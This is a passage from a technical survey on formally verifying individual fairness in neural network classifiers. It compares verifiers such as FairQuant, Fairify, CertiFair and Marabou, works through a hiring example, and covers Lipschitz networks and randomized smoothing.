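DeepGemini and Fairify both depend on solvers, which slow down sharply as networks grow. FairQuant, by Kim and colleagues, replaces the solver with two rounds of interval calculations for each box. One round computes a range O for the outputs of everyone in the box with the protected attribute set to 0, and the other computes a range O′ with it set to 1. The label is positive if the output is above zero, so there are three possible verdicts:

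- The box is fair if O and O′ both lie entirely above zero or both lie entirely below it.
- The box is unfair if one range lies entirely above zero and the other entirely below it.
- Otherwise, the box is undecided.

"Unfair" is a stronger verdict here than in Fairify, because it means that every person in the box gets a different label when the protected attribute changes. A box with one counterexample and many fairly treated people stays undecided, even though that counterexample proves that the network as a whole is not fair.

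FairQuant divides undecided boxes in two. It estimates the gradient for each attribute, which is how strongly the output responds to it, and multiplies this by the width of the attribute's range in the box. It then cuts the attribute with the largest product at its midpoint. After 15 cuts, a box fills about 1/33,000 of the domain, and FairQuant starts testing up to ten random people in it. If it finds a counterexample, it leaves the box undecided and moves on. Otherwise, it continues cutting up to a limit of 20 cuts.

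### A hiring example

Kim and colleagues illustrate the method with a small network for hiring decisions. An applicant has an interview score x₁ from 1 to 5, a sex x₂ (0 for women, 1 for men) and x₃ years of experience from 0 to 5. This gives 60 possible individuals, or 30 pairs who differ only in sex. The network computes

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.2x₃),
h₂ = ReLU(−0.2x₁ + 0.7x₂ + 0.4x₃),
o = 0.2h₁ − h₂,

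and recommends hiring if o is above zero.

FairQuant keeps each unit's bounds as formulas in x₁ and x₃ for as long as possible. For women, the sum inside h₁ runs from 2 to 16, so this unit is always on and equals 2x₁ + 1.2x₃. The sum inside h₂, z = −0.2x₁ + 0.4x₃, runs from −1 to 1.8, so this unit can be on or off. FairQuant encloses it between two straight lines with slope 1.8/2.8 ≈ 0.643:

0.643z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.643(z + 1).

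Substituting these bounds and the extreme values of x₁ and x₃ into the formula for o gives a range from −0.2 to 2.64 for women and from −0.8 to about 2.37 for men. Both ranges include zero, so the box is undecided.

The gradient is at most 0.6 for the interview score and 0.24 for experience. Multiplying these by the widths of their ranges, 4 and 5, gives 2.4 and 1.2, so FairQuant splits the range of the interview score, which has the larger product. For scores of 4 and 5, the new output ranges are 1.49 to 2.65 for women and 1.0 to 2.36 for men. Both lie above zero, so everyone in this box gets a positive label. The box contains 12 of the 30 pairs, so the certified share is 40%. After another split, FairQuant proves that the six pairs with a score of 3 are also fair, which raises the share to 60%.

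Plain interval arithmetic could not have certified the first of these boxes. For men with scores of 4 and 5, h₁ lies between 8.5 and 16.5 and h₂ between 0 and 1.9, so the lower bound for the output would be 0.2 × 8.5 − 1.9 = −0.2. This bound combines the smallest h₁, which requires no experience, with the largest h₂, which requires five years. Formulas avoid much of this error because they retain x₃ in both units.

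The pairs with scores of 1 and 2 remain. Their exact outputs are as follows.

| Years of experience | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 1, woman | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.12 | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Score 1, man | 0.00 | −0.16 | −0.32 | −0.48 | −0.64 | −0.80 |
| Score 2, woman | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Score 2, man | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.12 | −0.04 | −0.20 |

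Six of these 12 pairs get different labels, always to the man's disadvantage. The network therefore treats 24 of all 30 pairs fairly, so further cuts could raise the certified share to at most 80%.

### Results on 32 networks

Kim and colleagues tested FairQuant on Biswas and Rajan's 25 networks and on seven that they trained on COMPAS themselves, with 24 to 10,000 hidden units. They used sex as the protected attribute for Adult, age for German Credit and Bank Marketing, and race for COMPAS. For comparison, they ran Fairify with the same attributes, so its results differ somewhat from those Biswas and Rajan reported. The table shows a selection of the results. Fairify's share is the percentage of its boxes that it proved fair.

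| Network | Hidden units | Accuracy | Certified by Fairify | Certified by FairQuant | FairQuant's counterexamples | FairQuant's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-1 | 24 | 85.2% | 0.03% | 90.7% | 6,151 | 3 s |
| AC-4 | 200 | 84.9% | 0% | 24.8% | 61,324 | 8 min |
| AC-5 | 128 | 85.2% | 0% | 19.1% | 71,012 | 4 min |
| AC-7 | 124 | 84.9% | 0.01% | 31.7% | 25,588 | 4 min |
| BM-4 | 300 | 89.6% | 3.7% | 87.0% | 5,135 | 71 s |
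| GC-3 | 9 | 75.3% | 3.0% | 58.4% | 25,963 | 7 s |
| GC-5 | 124 | 69.3% | 0% | 99.8% | 9 | 1 s |
| compas-7 | 10,000 | 72.5% | 0% | 97.6% | 15 | 101 s |

FairQuant found counterexamples in all 32 networks, compared with 20 for Fairify. It certified between 19% and 99.8% of the input domain, depending on the network. No FairQuant run took longer than about eight minutes, while Fairify usually used its full 30 minutes.

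GC-3 shows why the shares differ so much. Fairify found a counterexample in 194 of its 201 boxes and proved six fair. Fairify fixes its boxes in advance, so one counterexample prevents it from certifying anyone else in the same box. FairQuant kept dividing the domain into smaller boxes and found that most of it was fair.

A network that uses the protected attribute at all will rarely pass the full test. Suppose a network approves applicants whose score g(x) + 0.01s is above zero, where s is the protected attribute. Changing s from 0 to 1 raises the score by only 0.01, but it turns a rejection into an approval for anyone with g(x) between −0.01 and 0. In a domain with trillions of records, some are very likely to fall in that band. The existence of a counterexample is therefore a poor measure of how unfair a network is.

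FairQuant's design also leaves part of the domain undecided even when a network is perfectly fair. Suppose a network ignores s and outputs x − 0.5 for x between 0 and 1. The two ranges O and O′ are always identical, but both include zero in any box that contains x = 0.5. FairQuant does not use the fact that the two outputs are equal for each person, so it cannot certify that box, however small. A solver that compares two copies can, because x − 0.5 cannot be positive in one copy and negative in the other. The loss is negligible with one attribute, but with a dozen, 20 cuts leave most attributes with only two or four intervals, so the border between the two labels can run through a large share of the boxes. AC-5's undecided 81% may therefore include many people whom the network treats fairly.

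FairQuant's result on the largest network, which has 10,000 units, is weaker evidence of speed than the network's size suggests, because the input domain appears to be small. For each of the seven COMPAS networks, the percentage of the domain that FairQuant found unfair equals the number of counterexamples divided by 624, up to rounding. The domain therefore appears to contain only 624 combinations of the five unprotected attributes. If so, FairQuant could split it into single combinations, which would explain why nothing remained undecided, and running the network on all 1,248 records would have given the same answer without a verifier. Adult is a harder test, with 13 attributes, and FairQuant needed eight minutes to certify a quarter of its domain for a network with 200 units.

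A high share may also mean that a network gives almost everyone the same label, which leaves few opportunities to treat people differently. GC-4 and GC-5 have the highest shares, 99.7% and 99.8%, but their accuracies are 70.7% and 69.3%, close to the 70% that always predicting a good credit risk would achieve. Accuracy does not determine the share, however. AC-1 and AC-5 are equally accurate, yet FairQuant certified 91% of the domain for AC-1 and 19% for AC-5.

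### What a certified share measures

FairQuant calculates a box's share of the domain by multiplying the widths of the box's unprotected attributes and dividing by the same product for the domain. Kim and colleagues prove that the certified share is never higher than the true percentage of fairly treated inputs. Both are percentages of the domain's volume, and people are not spread evenly through it. Suppose incomes in the domain run from zero to $1 million, but 99% of applicants earn less than $100,000. A network whose decisions depend on sex for everyone below $100,000 and for no one above it could have a certified share of 90%, although the proof covers only 1% of the applicants.

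Kim and colleagues point out that the calculation could use a realistic distribution instead of a uniform one. That distribution would have to describe how attributes occur together, because much of the box contains people who cannot exist. The Adult dataset records education twice, once as one of 16 categories and once as a number from 1 to 16. The box allows all 256 combinations, but only 16 of them (about 6%) are consistent. For AC-1, 91% of the domain is certified and 9% is undecided. In principle, every real person could fall in the undecided 9%.

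Counterexamples can also be impossible records. Fairify's counterexample for AC-3 consists of two people who, under the usual alphabetical coding of the categories, each have a bachelor's degree according to one column and a master's degree according to the other. Huang and colleagues explain that a verifier needs additional constraints to exclude such records. For example, if a dataset uses a separate column for each category, the constraints must require exactly one of these columns to contain a 1.

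Tests on real records found few violations, even in a network with a low certified share. Huang and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 records from the data and changed the protected attribute at random. For the 12 Adult networks, changing race altered between 0.8% and 2.5% of the labels. AC-5 had the highest rate, and its certified share is 19%. That share concerns sex, not race, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is too large to read the undecided 81% as an estimate of how many people the network treats unfairly. The tests found no violations for four of the Bank Marketing networks, yet counterexamples exist for each of them.

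A developer can count the current customers a network treats unequally by flipping the protected attribute in their records. A certified share of the input domain covers combinations of attributes that have not occurred yet, and it is more useful if the developer first removes the impossible combinations. Fairify partly supports this because it can restrict its query to a target group, such as salespeople with at least a high-school education who work more than 50 hours a week.

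### Other searches with two copies

Later verifiers have kept the two-copy construction but changed the search method. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents HyFair, which uses MILP to find the largest difference in score between the copies. A network counts as fair if this difference is at most 0.05. HyFair found more counterexamples than Fairify in the same time on 17 of 20 networks. The counterexamples from MILP came from different parts of the domain, while those from the SMT solver tended to lie close together.

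HyFair also measures how severe the violations are. It divides the scores from 0 to 1 into 20 intervals and counts how many of them a person's score can reach when only the protected attributes change. Starting from the counterexamples that MILP finds, a random search looks for the person with the highest count. For six of the 12 Adult networks, it found people whose scores reached all 20 intervals, so the network would score such a person below 0.05 or above 0.95 depending only on the protected attributes. The highest count for the Bank Marketing networks was 9. A certified share does not reflect these differences in severity, because it counts a change in score from 0.49 to 0.51 the same as one from 0.01 to 0.99.

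Akash and colleagues describe two Bank Marketing networks, BM-4 and BM-7, as certified because MILP found no counterexamples, but their own results show that Fairify found counterexamples in both. For BM-7, the scores for one person reached about five intervals on average, which is incompatible with a maximum difference of 0.05. For each network, FairQuant also found thousands of people whose labels changed with age. The MILP solver had a 100-second limit and most likely ran out of time, in which case the verdict for these networks should have been "undecided".

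PyFair, by Huang and colleagues, explores a network one path at a time. It runs the network on a record and notes which units are on. An SMT solver then looks for a record that produces a different pattern, and the process repeats. This is called concolic testing because it combines concrete values with symbolic conditions. A version that starts from given records and uses a single copy of the network found counterexamples in 23 of Biswas and Rajan's 25 networks, compared with 19 for Fairify, but some of its searches took 10 to 17 hours, while Fairify had a 30-minute limit. The two-copy version searches for both people in a counterexample at once and can change several protected attributes together. It found counterexamples in 15 of 17 networks.

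PyFair proves a network fair if it explores all paths without finding a counterexample. To test this, Huang and colleagues took five German Credit networks and set all weights on age to zero, so that age could not affect the output. PyFair proved two of them fair within the 30-minute limit. One had ten hidden units and took 40 seconds, and the other had nine and finished two seconds before the limit. PyFair could not decide the networks with 50, 100 and 124 units, although their fairness is evident from the zero weights.

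### Counting only confident decisions

*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) relaxes the requirement near the border between two labels. It requires two similar people to get the same label only if the network's confidence for one of them, the probability it assigns to the label it chooses, exceeds a threshold κ. Marabou verifies this condition using two copies of the network and a piecewise linear approximation of softmax, the function that turns outputs into probabilities.

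Marabou proved a German Credit network with at most 50 hidden units fair with respect to sex in 10 seconds and age in 11 seconds, both at a confidence threshold of κ = 0.5. With two possible labels, the confidence is never below 0.5, so this threshold excludes only exact ties and the proofs cover practically the whole domain. The network's accuracy was 71%, barely above the 70% for a constant answer. Marabou also found pairs of nearby inputs that the network labeled differently, so the network itself was not constant.

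On COMPAS, the solver found counterexamples for ethnicity at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.99. At 0.999, it proved the network fair after almost three hours. Because this network has three labels, the softmax approximation can be off by about 0.17, so the network's actual confidence on a counterexample may be below the threshold. When Athavale and colleagues ran the network on the counterexample for 0.99, its actual confidence was 0.969. The network is therefore unfair at thresholds below 0.969 and fair at 0.999 and above, with the range between undecided.

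A high confidence threshold makes the condition easier to prove because it excludes more applicants. A small effect of sex or race is most likely to decide the outcome for applicants whose chances are close to even, but the condition does not cover two such applicants if the network's confidence is low for both. A network whose confidence never exceeds 0.7 satisfies the condition at κ = 0.75 however it treats people, because the condition applies to nobody. An auditor who receives such a proof would need to know what percentage of real applicants the network classifies with confidence above the threshold.

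## Guarantees for all pairs of people within a set distance

A bank may want to treat a man and a woman alike even if their incomes differ by a few hundred dollars. Attribute-flip fairness does not require this. A global guarantee of distance-based fairness covers every pair of people in the input domain who are within distance ε of each other. This requirement can easily be too strict, because small differences add up.

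### The chain argument

Suppose that any two people within ε of each other must get the same label. Suppose also that the domain is connected, so that small steps lead from any record to any other without leaving it. Take two people x and y at distance D and place intermediate records on the line between them:

x = x₀, x₁, x₂, …, xₙ = y,

with neighbours at most ε apart. This takes D/ε steps, rounded up. Each neighbouring pair is similar, so

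f(x₀) = f(x₁) = … = f(xₙ),

and x and y get the same label. Since x and y could be anyone, the classifier is constant. A smaller ε only makes the chain longer. If incomes run from zero to $100,000 and ε is $1,000, a hundred steps link the poorest applicant to the richest.

Some definitions apply only to pairs that differ in the protected attribute, so they do not compare two women with nearly equal incomes. The chain can still connect these women by alternating between the sexes, as in the earlier example of the man of 20 and the woman of 25. Men and women with equal incomes also form similar pairs, so the chain reaches both sexes at every income and the classifier is again constant.

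Definitions that require several protected attributes to change at once have a different flaw because they can miss discrimination based on a combination of those attributes. With two yes-or-no attributes, the formula in Athavale and colleagues' paper compares (0, 0) only with (1, 1), and (0, 1) only with (1, 0). A classifier that approves everyone in groups (0, 0) and (1, 1) and rejects everyone else would pass, although it uses only the protected attributes.

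The basic argument comes from work on robustness. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, point out that any classifier with more than one label has inputs arbitrarily close to the border between labels. According to *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024), a network can use both labels and still be globally robust only if they are separated by a strip of width ε in which both labels are acceptable.

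If similar people must share a category such as occupation, no chain of similar people connects a clerk to an engineer, and the classifier may label the two differently. Among people with the same combination of categories, however, the label still cannot depend on age, income or any other numerical attribute that may vary within a pair. Recording an attribute in whole numbers can have the same effect as a category. If the bank records age in whole years and the tolerance is six months, similar people must have the same recorded age, so no chain connects people whose recorded ages differ.

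A useful global guarantee must therefore limit scores instead of labels, or cover only part of the domain. A limit on scores allows differences to accumulate along the chain. With ε = 0.2 and a largest permitted score gap of δ = 0.05, five steps cover a distance of 1, so the scores of two people that far apart can differ by up to 0.25.

### The largest difference in score

Benussi and colleagues limit scores. For a trained network f, they look for

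δₘₐₓ = max |f(x′) − f(x″)| over all x′ and x″ with d(x′, x″) ≤ ε.

Both people are unknowns in this problem, so every approximation must hold across the whole domain and not just near one given input.

A MILP solver needs linear constraints, but the final sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is an S-shaped curve in the output z. Fairify can leave out the sigmoid because it compares only labels, but differences between scores depend on the curve. For example, outputs of 0 and 1 give probabilities of 0.50 and 0.73, while outputs of 5 and 6 give 0.993 and 0.998.

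Benussi and colleagues enclose the sigmoid curve between straight lines. They compute the range of z by interval bound propagation and cut it into pieces in which the curve bends only one way. Where the sigmoid flattens out, the line joining the two ends of a piece lies below the curve and the tangent at the midpoint lies above it. Where the sigmoid steepens, the tangent lies below the curve and the joining line lies above it. Between z = 0 and z = 1, the lower line rises from 0.500 to 0.731 and the upper one from 0.505 to 0.740, so they are never more than 0.009 apart. Whole-number variables record which piece z lies in. The experiments use 32 pieces, and the error shrinks towards zero as the number of pieces grows.

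The MILP also has to approximate the distance. With a Mahalanobis distance, the people within ε of a given person form an ellipsoid, which the MILP replaces with a surrounding box. The box's corners are 1.4ε from that person in two dimensions and 6ε in 36. The solver's result δ\* can therefore exceed δₘₐₓ but never falls below it.

Benussi and colleagues also use the MILP during training. For each training record xᵢ, it finds the similar person xᵢ\* whose score differs most from that of xᵢ. The training loss is

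λL(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + (1 − λ)|f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ\*)|,

where L is the prediction error. With λ = 0.5, a record with an error of 0.40 and a gap of 0.20 contributes 0.30. Benussi and colleagues set λ to 1, which gives ordinary training, for the first half of the run and to 0.5 for the second half.

The training searches cover only pairs that include a training record, and the weights change again after each search, so the certificate comes from a separate MILP over all pairs. The solver runs this MILP on the final weights with a limit of 180 seconds. The table gives average results for ε = 0.2. The networks have one or two hidden layers with at most 64 units each, and the times are for networks with two layers of 16 units. Credit is a dataset of 30,000 people used to predict missed payments.

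| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Certified bound δ\* | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Deletion | 83.1% | 71.8% | 0.848 | 22 s |
| Adult | SenSR | 69.4% | 74.3% | 0.063 | 22 s |
| Adult | MILP | 71.5% | 76.1% | 0.006 | 5.9 h |
| Credit | Deletion | 81.7% | 64.8% | 0.230 | 30 s |
| Credit | SenSR | 74.3% | 68.7% | 0.024 | 9 s |
| Credit | MILP | 77.9% | 69.9% | 0.008 | 11.8 h |
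| German Credit | Deletion | 75.1% | 62.3% | 0.090 | 6 s |
| German Credit | SenSR | 70.5% | 71.9% | 0.107 | 5 s |
| German Credit | MILP | 68.5% | 71.9% | 0.002 | 19 min |

After deletion, the upper limit on the difference between two similar people's scores in Adult was 0.848, though no pair need differ by that much. MILP training reduced the limit to 0.006, about a tenth of the limit for SenSR, and balanced accuracy was at least as high on all three datasets. None of the MILP-trained networks' average ordinary accuracies exceeds that of a constant answer, which would be right about 76% of the time on this version of Adult, 78% on Credit and 70% on German Credit. The networks do not give constant answers, however, because their balanced accuracy would then be 50%.

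For networks with more than one hidden layer, Benussi and colleagues report that MILP training improved on SenSR by an average factor of 27,739. The averages in the table differ by factors of only about 3 to 50. The larger figure is probably due to a few networks with bounds close to zero, since a network that gave everyone the same score would have a bound of zero and make the factor infinite.

Training time grows quickly with network size. A network with 100 hidden units took nine hours to train on Adult and reached a bound of 0.0007, while SenSR's bound was 0.042. Certifying a finished network is much faster. On a dataset of crime rates in US communities, the solver found informative bounds within three minutes for networks with two layers of up to 2,048 units, although the bounds tended to be looser for larger networks.

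A small δ\* does not mean that similar people get the same decision. Take any network f and define

g(x) = 0.5 + 0.01(f(x) − 0.5).

All of g's scores lie between 0.495 and 0.505, so no two people's scores can differ by more than 0.01. But g exceeds 0.5 exactly when f does. If f gives a man 0.9 and a similar woman 0.1, g gives them 0.504 and 0.496, so a bank with a cutoff of 0.5 still approves only the man.

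The MILP-trained Adult networks may be partly of this kind. If a numerical attribute is scaled from 0 to 1, its full range is five steps of 0.2, so with a bound of 0.006 per step, changing that attribute alone can change the score by at most 0.03. The prediction error in the loss discourages such flat scores, but the fairness term encourages them. A bound on scores is most informative where the score itself is the outcome, such as an interest rate or the chance of winning a school place in a lottery. For a bank with a cutoff of 0.5, a bound of 0.006 guarantees the same decision for everyone similar to an applicant only if that applicant scores above 0.506 or below 0.494, so an auditor would need to know how many applicants do.

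### CertiFair and equal labels

*CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2023) requires similar people to get the same label. It counts two people as similar if |xᵢ − xᵢ′| ≤ δᵢ for every attribute i, where each attribute has its own tolerance δᵢ. The paper uses two versions of this condition. In the first, called attribute-flip fairness, the tolerance is zero for every attribute except the protected one. The second also lets numerical attributes differ slightly.

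The verifier uses the two-copy construction, which Khedr and Shoukry call a product network, and passes it to PeregriNN, a solver that replaces each ReLU unit with linear limits. The upper limit is the same straight line as in the hiring example, and the lower limits are zero and the unit's weighted sum. If no counterexample satisfies these loose limits, the network is fair. Otherwise, PeregriNN tightens the approximation and checks again. Given enough time, it always determines whether the network is fair.

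Khedr and Shoukry divide the domain into partitions, one for each combination of categories, and report the percentage of partitions without a counterexample. This measure is coarse. All their figures for German Credit are multiples of 1/81, up to rounding, so that domain apparently has only 81 partitions, and a counterexample in one partition lowers the result by 1.2 percentage points.

Under the wider condition, everyone in a certified partition must get the same label, because a chain of small steps in the numerical attributes connects them. If every numerical attribute has a positive tolerance, a network with a certified share of 100% decides by category alone. On Adult, such a network would give two people with the same categories the same label even if one works 20 hours a week and the other 60. Athavale and colleagues make this objection to both CertiFair and Fairify, and note that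 it rules out the definition for robustness. The objection does not apply to attribute-flip fairness, which allows no steps in the other attributes.

To make networks fairer, Khedr and Shoukry add a penalty to the training loss. Ideally, it would be the largest difference in score between two similar people. They replace this with an upper bound that is easier to compute:

max over similar pairs |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ max over all pairs |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ U.

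The middle expression no longer requires the two people to be similar, so it equals the gap between the highest and lowest scores in the domain. The penalty therefore pushes all scores closer together, including those of dissimilar people. Suppose a network ignores sex and its scores rise from 0.1 to 0.9 with education. It satisfies attribute-flip fairness, yet U is at least 0.8. Khedr and Shoukry prove that a network with U = 0 at the end of training is fair, but such a network gives everyone the same score. The certified shares in the table come from running the verifier on the final weights.

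| Condition | Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with penalty | Certified, ordinary | Certified, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute flip | Adult | 84.6% | 82.3% | 1.8% | 97.9% |
| Attribute flip | German Credit | 75.3% | 72.7% | 14.8% | 92.6% |
| Attribute flip | COMPAS | 68.3% | 65.1% | 47.2% | 100% |
| Attribute flip | Law School | 87.6% | 84.9% | 34.2% | 70.1% |
| Wider | Adult | 84.6% | 82.3% | 6.4% | 100% |
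| Wider | German Credit | 75.3% | 73.0% | 8.6% | 95.1% |
| Wider | COMPAS | 68.3% | 65.1% | 11.1% | 100% |
| Wider | Law School | 87.6% | 79.9% | 6.9% | 51.9% |

The 96% improvement that the paper highlights matches the first row, where the certified share rises by 96 percentage points and accuracy falls by about two. This row uses the attribute-flip condition, so the chain argument does not weaken the result. Deleting the protected column would have guaranteed fairness under this condition on 100% of the domain without a verifier, although the penalty may also reduce the influence of proxies by flattening the network.

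The two halves of the table are hard to compare. Every attribute-flip pair also meets the wider condition, so a network cannot pass the wider test in more partitions than the narrower one. Yet the ordinary Adult network passes the wider test in 6.4% of partitions and the narrower test in 1.8%. The two tests must differ in their partitions, input ranges, protected attributes or networks.

On Law School, the penalty under the wider condition also cut the proportion of positive decisions from 21.5% to 9.1%, a sign that the network was moving towards giving everyone the same answer. Another penalty, which bounds the worst prediction error among people similar to each training record, worked better on this dataset. Under the attribute-flip condition, training with it gave a network with 86.7% accuracy and 86.5% of the partitions certified.

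An earlier version of the paper, by Khedr and Shoukry (2022), shows the effect of the penalty's weight on German Credit under the wider condition. As the weight rose from 0.0001 to 0.02, the certified share rose from 8.6% to 98.8%, while accuracy stayed between 72% and 75%. With 300 test records, the standard error is about 2.6 points, so these accuracies are practically indistinguishable. At a weight of 0.05, the certified share reached 100%, but accuracy fell to 66.3%, below the roughly 70% achieved by always predicting the more common class.

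Khedr and Shoukry also tested whether checks around the training records can replace a global check. With a tolerance of 0.03, the verifier found no counterexample around any training record in the Adult dataset, yet it certified only 66% of the partitions. The remaining partitions must contain a border between labels, apparently in regions without training records.

The networks in these experiments have two hidden layers of 20 units, or 30 for German Credit. Khedr and Shoukry report that even much larger networks train in under 20 minutes, compared with the nine hours that Benussi and colleagues needed for 100 units. Computing U takes one pass of interval-style bounds, whereas MILP training solves an optimisation problem for every record in a batch. Certification can still be slow, because the number of partitions grows exponentially with the number of categorical attributes.

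### Exempting the border and rounding the inputs

A verifier can also avoid the chain argument by exempting people near the border between labels. Athavale and colleagues did this with the confidence threshold κ, which they also applied to robustness, where all numerical attributes may vary. For German Credit, the solver found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proofs above 0.75. For Adult, it found proofs at every threshold from 0.5 up, in 50 seconds or less.

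The chain argument gives a simpler explanation for why the Adult result looks strong. With two labels, a threshold of 0.5 exempts almost nobody, though the approximation of the probabilities may exempt a few more people, up to a confidence of about 0.51. Within any combination of categories, the network must then give everyone the same label or have nearly equal scores for the two labels across a wide strip. Its accuracy of 77% is only slightly above what a constant answer would achieve, which suggests that it makes little use of the numerical attributes.

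Rounding the inputs is another option. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the usual units of a neural network with logic gates. Each gate combines two yes-or-no inputs using an operation selected during training, such as "and" or "exclusive or". The network receives each numerical attribute as one of at most 20 ranges, so two people who differ only in age always get the same label if their ages fall in the same range. If their ages fall in different ranges, they can get different labels even if they were born a day apart.

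Such a network uses no real-number arithmetic, so a SAT solver, which decides whether a logical formula can be true, can compare two copies exactly. Kresse and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates and searched for the lowest confidence threshold at which changing only sex or ethnicity never changes the label. The search finished within eight hours for every network except those for German Credit with more than 100 gates per layer. For two example networks, one for COMPAS with 300 gates per layer and one for German Credit with 50, each query took less than ten seconds. These tests held all other attributes fixed. If similar people could be one range apart in those attributes, the chain argument would apply again, except to people below the confidence threshold.

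### Networks that cannot stretch distances

A network's architecture can also limit how far apart two people's scores can be, without any search for the worst pair. A function is 1-Lipschitz if any two outputs are at most as far apart as their inputs. A network made of 1-Lipschitz layers is 1-Lipschitz because no layer increases distances. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz. A layer that computes Wx + b multiplies distances by at most the largest singular value of the matrix W, so it is 1-Lipschitz if that value is kept at or below 1.

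To obtain a fairness guarantee, a developer can fix a matrix A, multiply every record by it and pass the result to a 1-Lipschitz network h. For any two people,

|h(Ax) − h(Ax′)| ≤ ‖A(x − x′)‖.

The right side is the length of A(x − x′) and serves as the distance between the two people. The network therefore satisfies Dwork and colleagues' original condition for this distance over the whole domain. If A multiplies the sex entry by zero, changing that entry does not change the score. Giving proxies smaller weights limits their influence on the score. A can also come from a distance learned from people's judgments.

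Suppose A keeps income and debts, both scaled from 0 to 1, and removes sex. A man and a woman whose incomes differ by 0.12 and whose debts differ by 0.16 are then at distance √(0.12² + 0.16²) = 0.2, and their scores differ by at most 0.2.

Suppose the bank approves scores above 0.5 and counts people within ε = 0.2 as similar. If an applicant scores 0.75, everyone similar scores at least 0.55, so the bank approves them all. If an applicant scores 0.55, a similar person may score as low as 0.35 and be rejected. The bound guarantees the same decision for all similar people only if the applicant scores above 0.7 or at most 0.3. Any chain of similar people from an approved applicant to a rejected one must include scores between these limits. Shrinking all scores towards 0.5 would not help, because it would move more applicants into the range without a guarantee.

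The abstention rule that Leino and colleagues propose for robustness can prevent opposite decisions for similar people. In this example, the network would refer applicants with scores from 0.4 to 0.6 to a loan officer. Everyone it approves then scores above 0.6 and everyone it rejects scores below 0.4, so an approved and a rejected applicant cannot be within 0.2 of each other. The network can still approve one person and refer a similar one, and the proof does not cover the officer's decisions.

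Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, review three ways to keep the layers within the limit. A penalty can push each W towards an orthogonal matrix, which preserves all lengths, but training usually stops short of an exact solution, so the bound is not strict. Another method trains unrestricted numbers θ and computes W from them by a formula that always gives an admissible matrix. One such formula is

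W = exp(θ − θᵀ),

where exp is the matrix exponential. In two dimensions, the result is a rotation, which cannot stretch anything. The third method starts from orthogonal matrices and changes the optimiser so that every update leads to another orthogonal matrix. Both the formula and the modified optimiser keep the network 1-Lipschitz at every step of training, so the fairness bound holds for the final weights without a separate certificate.

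Numerical errors can still break the guarantee. Some methods divide W by an estimate of its largest singular value, but the usual algorithm approaches that value from below, so the estimate can be too small and the largest singular value after division can exceed 1. If it is 1.05 in each of ten layers, the bound for the whole network is 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63, and people at distance 0.2 could have scores up to 0.33 apart. Brau and colleagues describe a study that found errors of this kind in Leino and colleagues' published code. One model was certified as robust on 98.4% of a test set of handwritten digits, but attacks succeeded more often than this certificate allows.

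The limit on slope can reduce accuracy. If the chance of repayment rises from 0.2 to 0.8 over a tenth of the income range, a 1-Lipschitz score can rise by only 0.1 there. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues note that Lipschitz constraints can become restrictive and describe a relaxation that requires a bound only near each person. The architecture need not reduce accuracy further. According to Brau and colleagues, 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, such as a credit score.

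Brau and colleagues' review concerns robustness, and most of its examples come from image recognition. Direct applications to fairness are older and use different constructions. *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework* (2019) restricts every weight to a range from −c to c and shows that the resulting Lipschitz constant bounds individual unfairness. The bound can be very loose. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs can stretch distances by up to 100c, so c must be at most 0.01 to guarantee a 1-Lipschitz layer. With c = 0.1, three such layers could stretch distances a thousandfold.

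### Smoothing a finished network

Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, obtain a global bound for any trained classifier without changing its weights. Their method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise t to a person's record and uses the probability that the original network approves the altered record as the new score:

h(x) = P[f(x + t) = approve].

The random change t has a density proportional to exp(−2d(0, t)), so large changes are less likely than small ones. If two people are at distance d, the densities of their altered records differ by a factor of at most c = e²ᵈ at every point. A result from data privacy theory then limits the difference between their scores to (c − 1)/(c + 1), which never exceeds d. At d = 0.2, for example, c is 1.49 and the limit is 0.197. The proof uses no property of f, so it covers a network of any size and all pairs of people.

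For a single attribute scaled from 0 to 1 and given a weight of 1, the noise changes the value by 0.5 on average, which is half its range. Lower weights require even more noise, and a weight of zero would require infinitely wide noise, so a developer who wants the protected attribute to have no effect should delete it first. Yeom and Fredrikson also prove a version of the guarantee with Gaussian noise. In experiments on four real datasets, networks smoothed this way were often about as accurate as the originals.

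The exact score is an average over infinitely many altered records, which a bank can only estimate by sampling. With 10,000 samples, the standard error is at most 0.005, so two estimated scores can differ by slightly more than the theorem's bound. Every decision requires 10,000 runs of the network, which is practical for a small network on tabular data.

Yeom and Fredrikson chose the distance for these experiments by fitting a linear model to the same data. A linear score with coefficients βᵢ satisfies the Lipschitz condition for the distance Σ|βᵢ||xᵢ − xᵢ′|, and these are the smallest weights for which it does. The smoothed network's guarantee is then proportional to that of the linear model, and people can inspect a linear model more easily than a network. But if past decisions were biased, the linear model may have a large coefficient for sex, and the guarantee would then allow very different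 scores for men and women with the same finances.

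## Certificates for individual people and for populations near the data

When a bank decides on one application, it only needs to know how its network treats people similar to that applicant. A proof for one applicant covers a small part of the input domain, so a solver can often finish it in less than a second. Such proofs are still useful despite the chain argument, because the bank can go without a certificate for people near the border between two labels.

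### The regulator, the producer and the consumer

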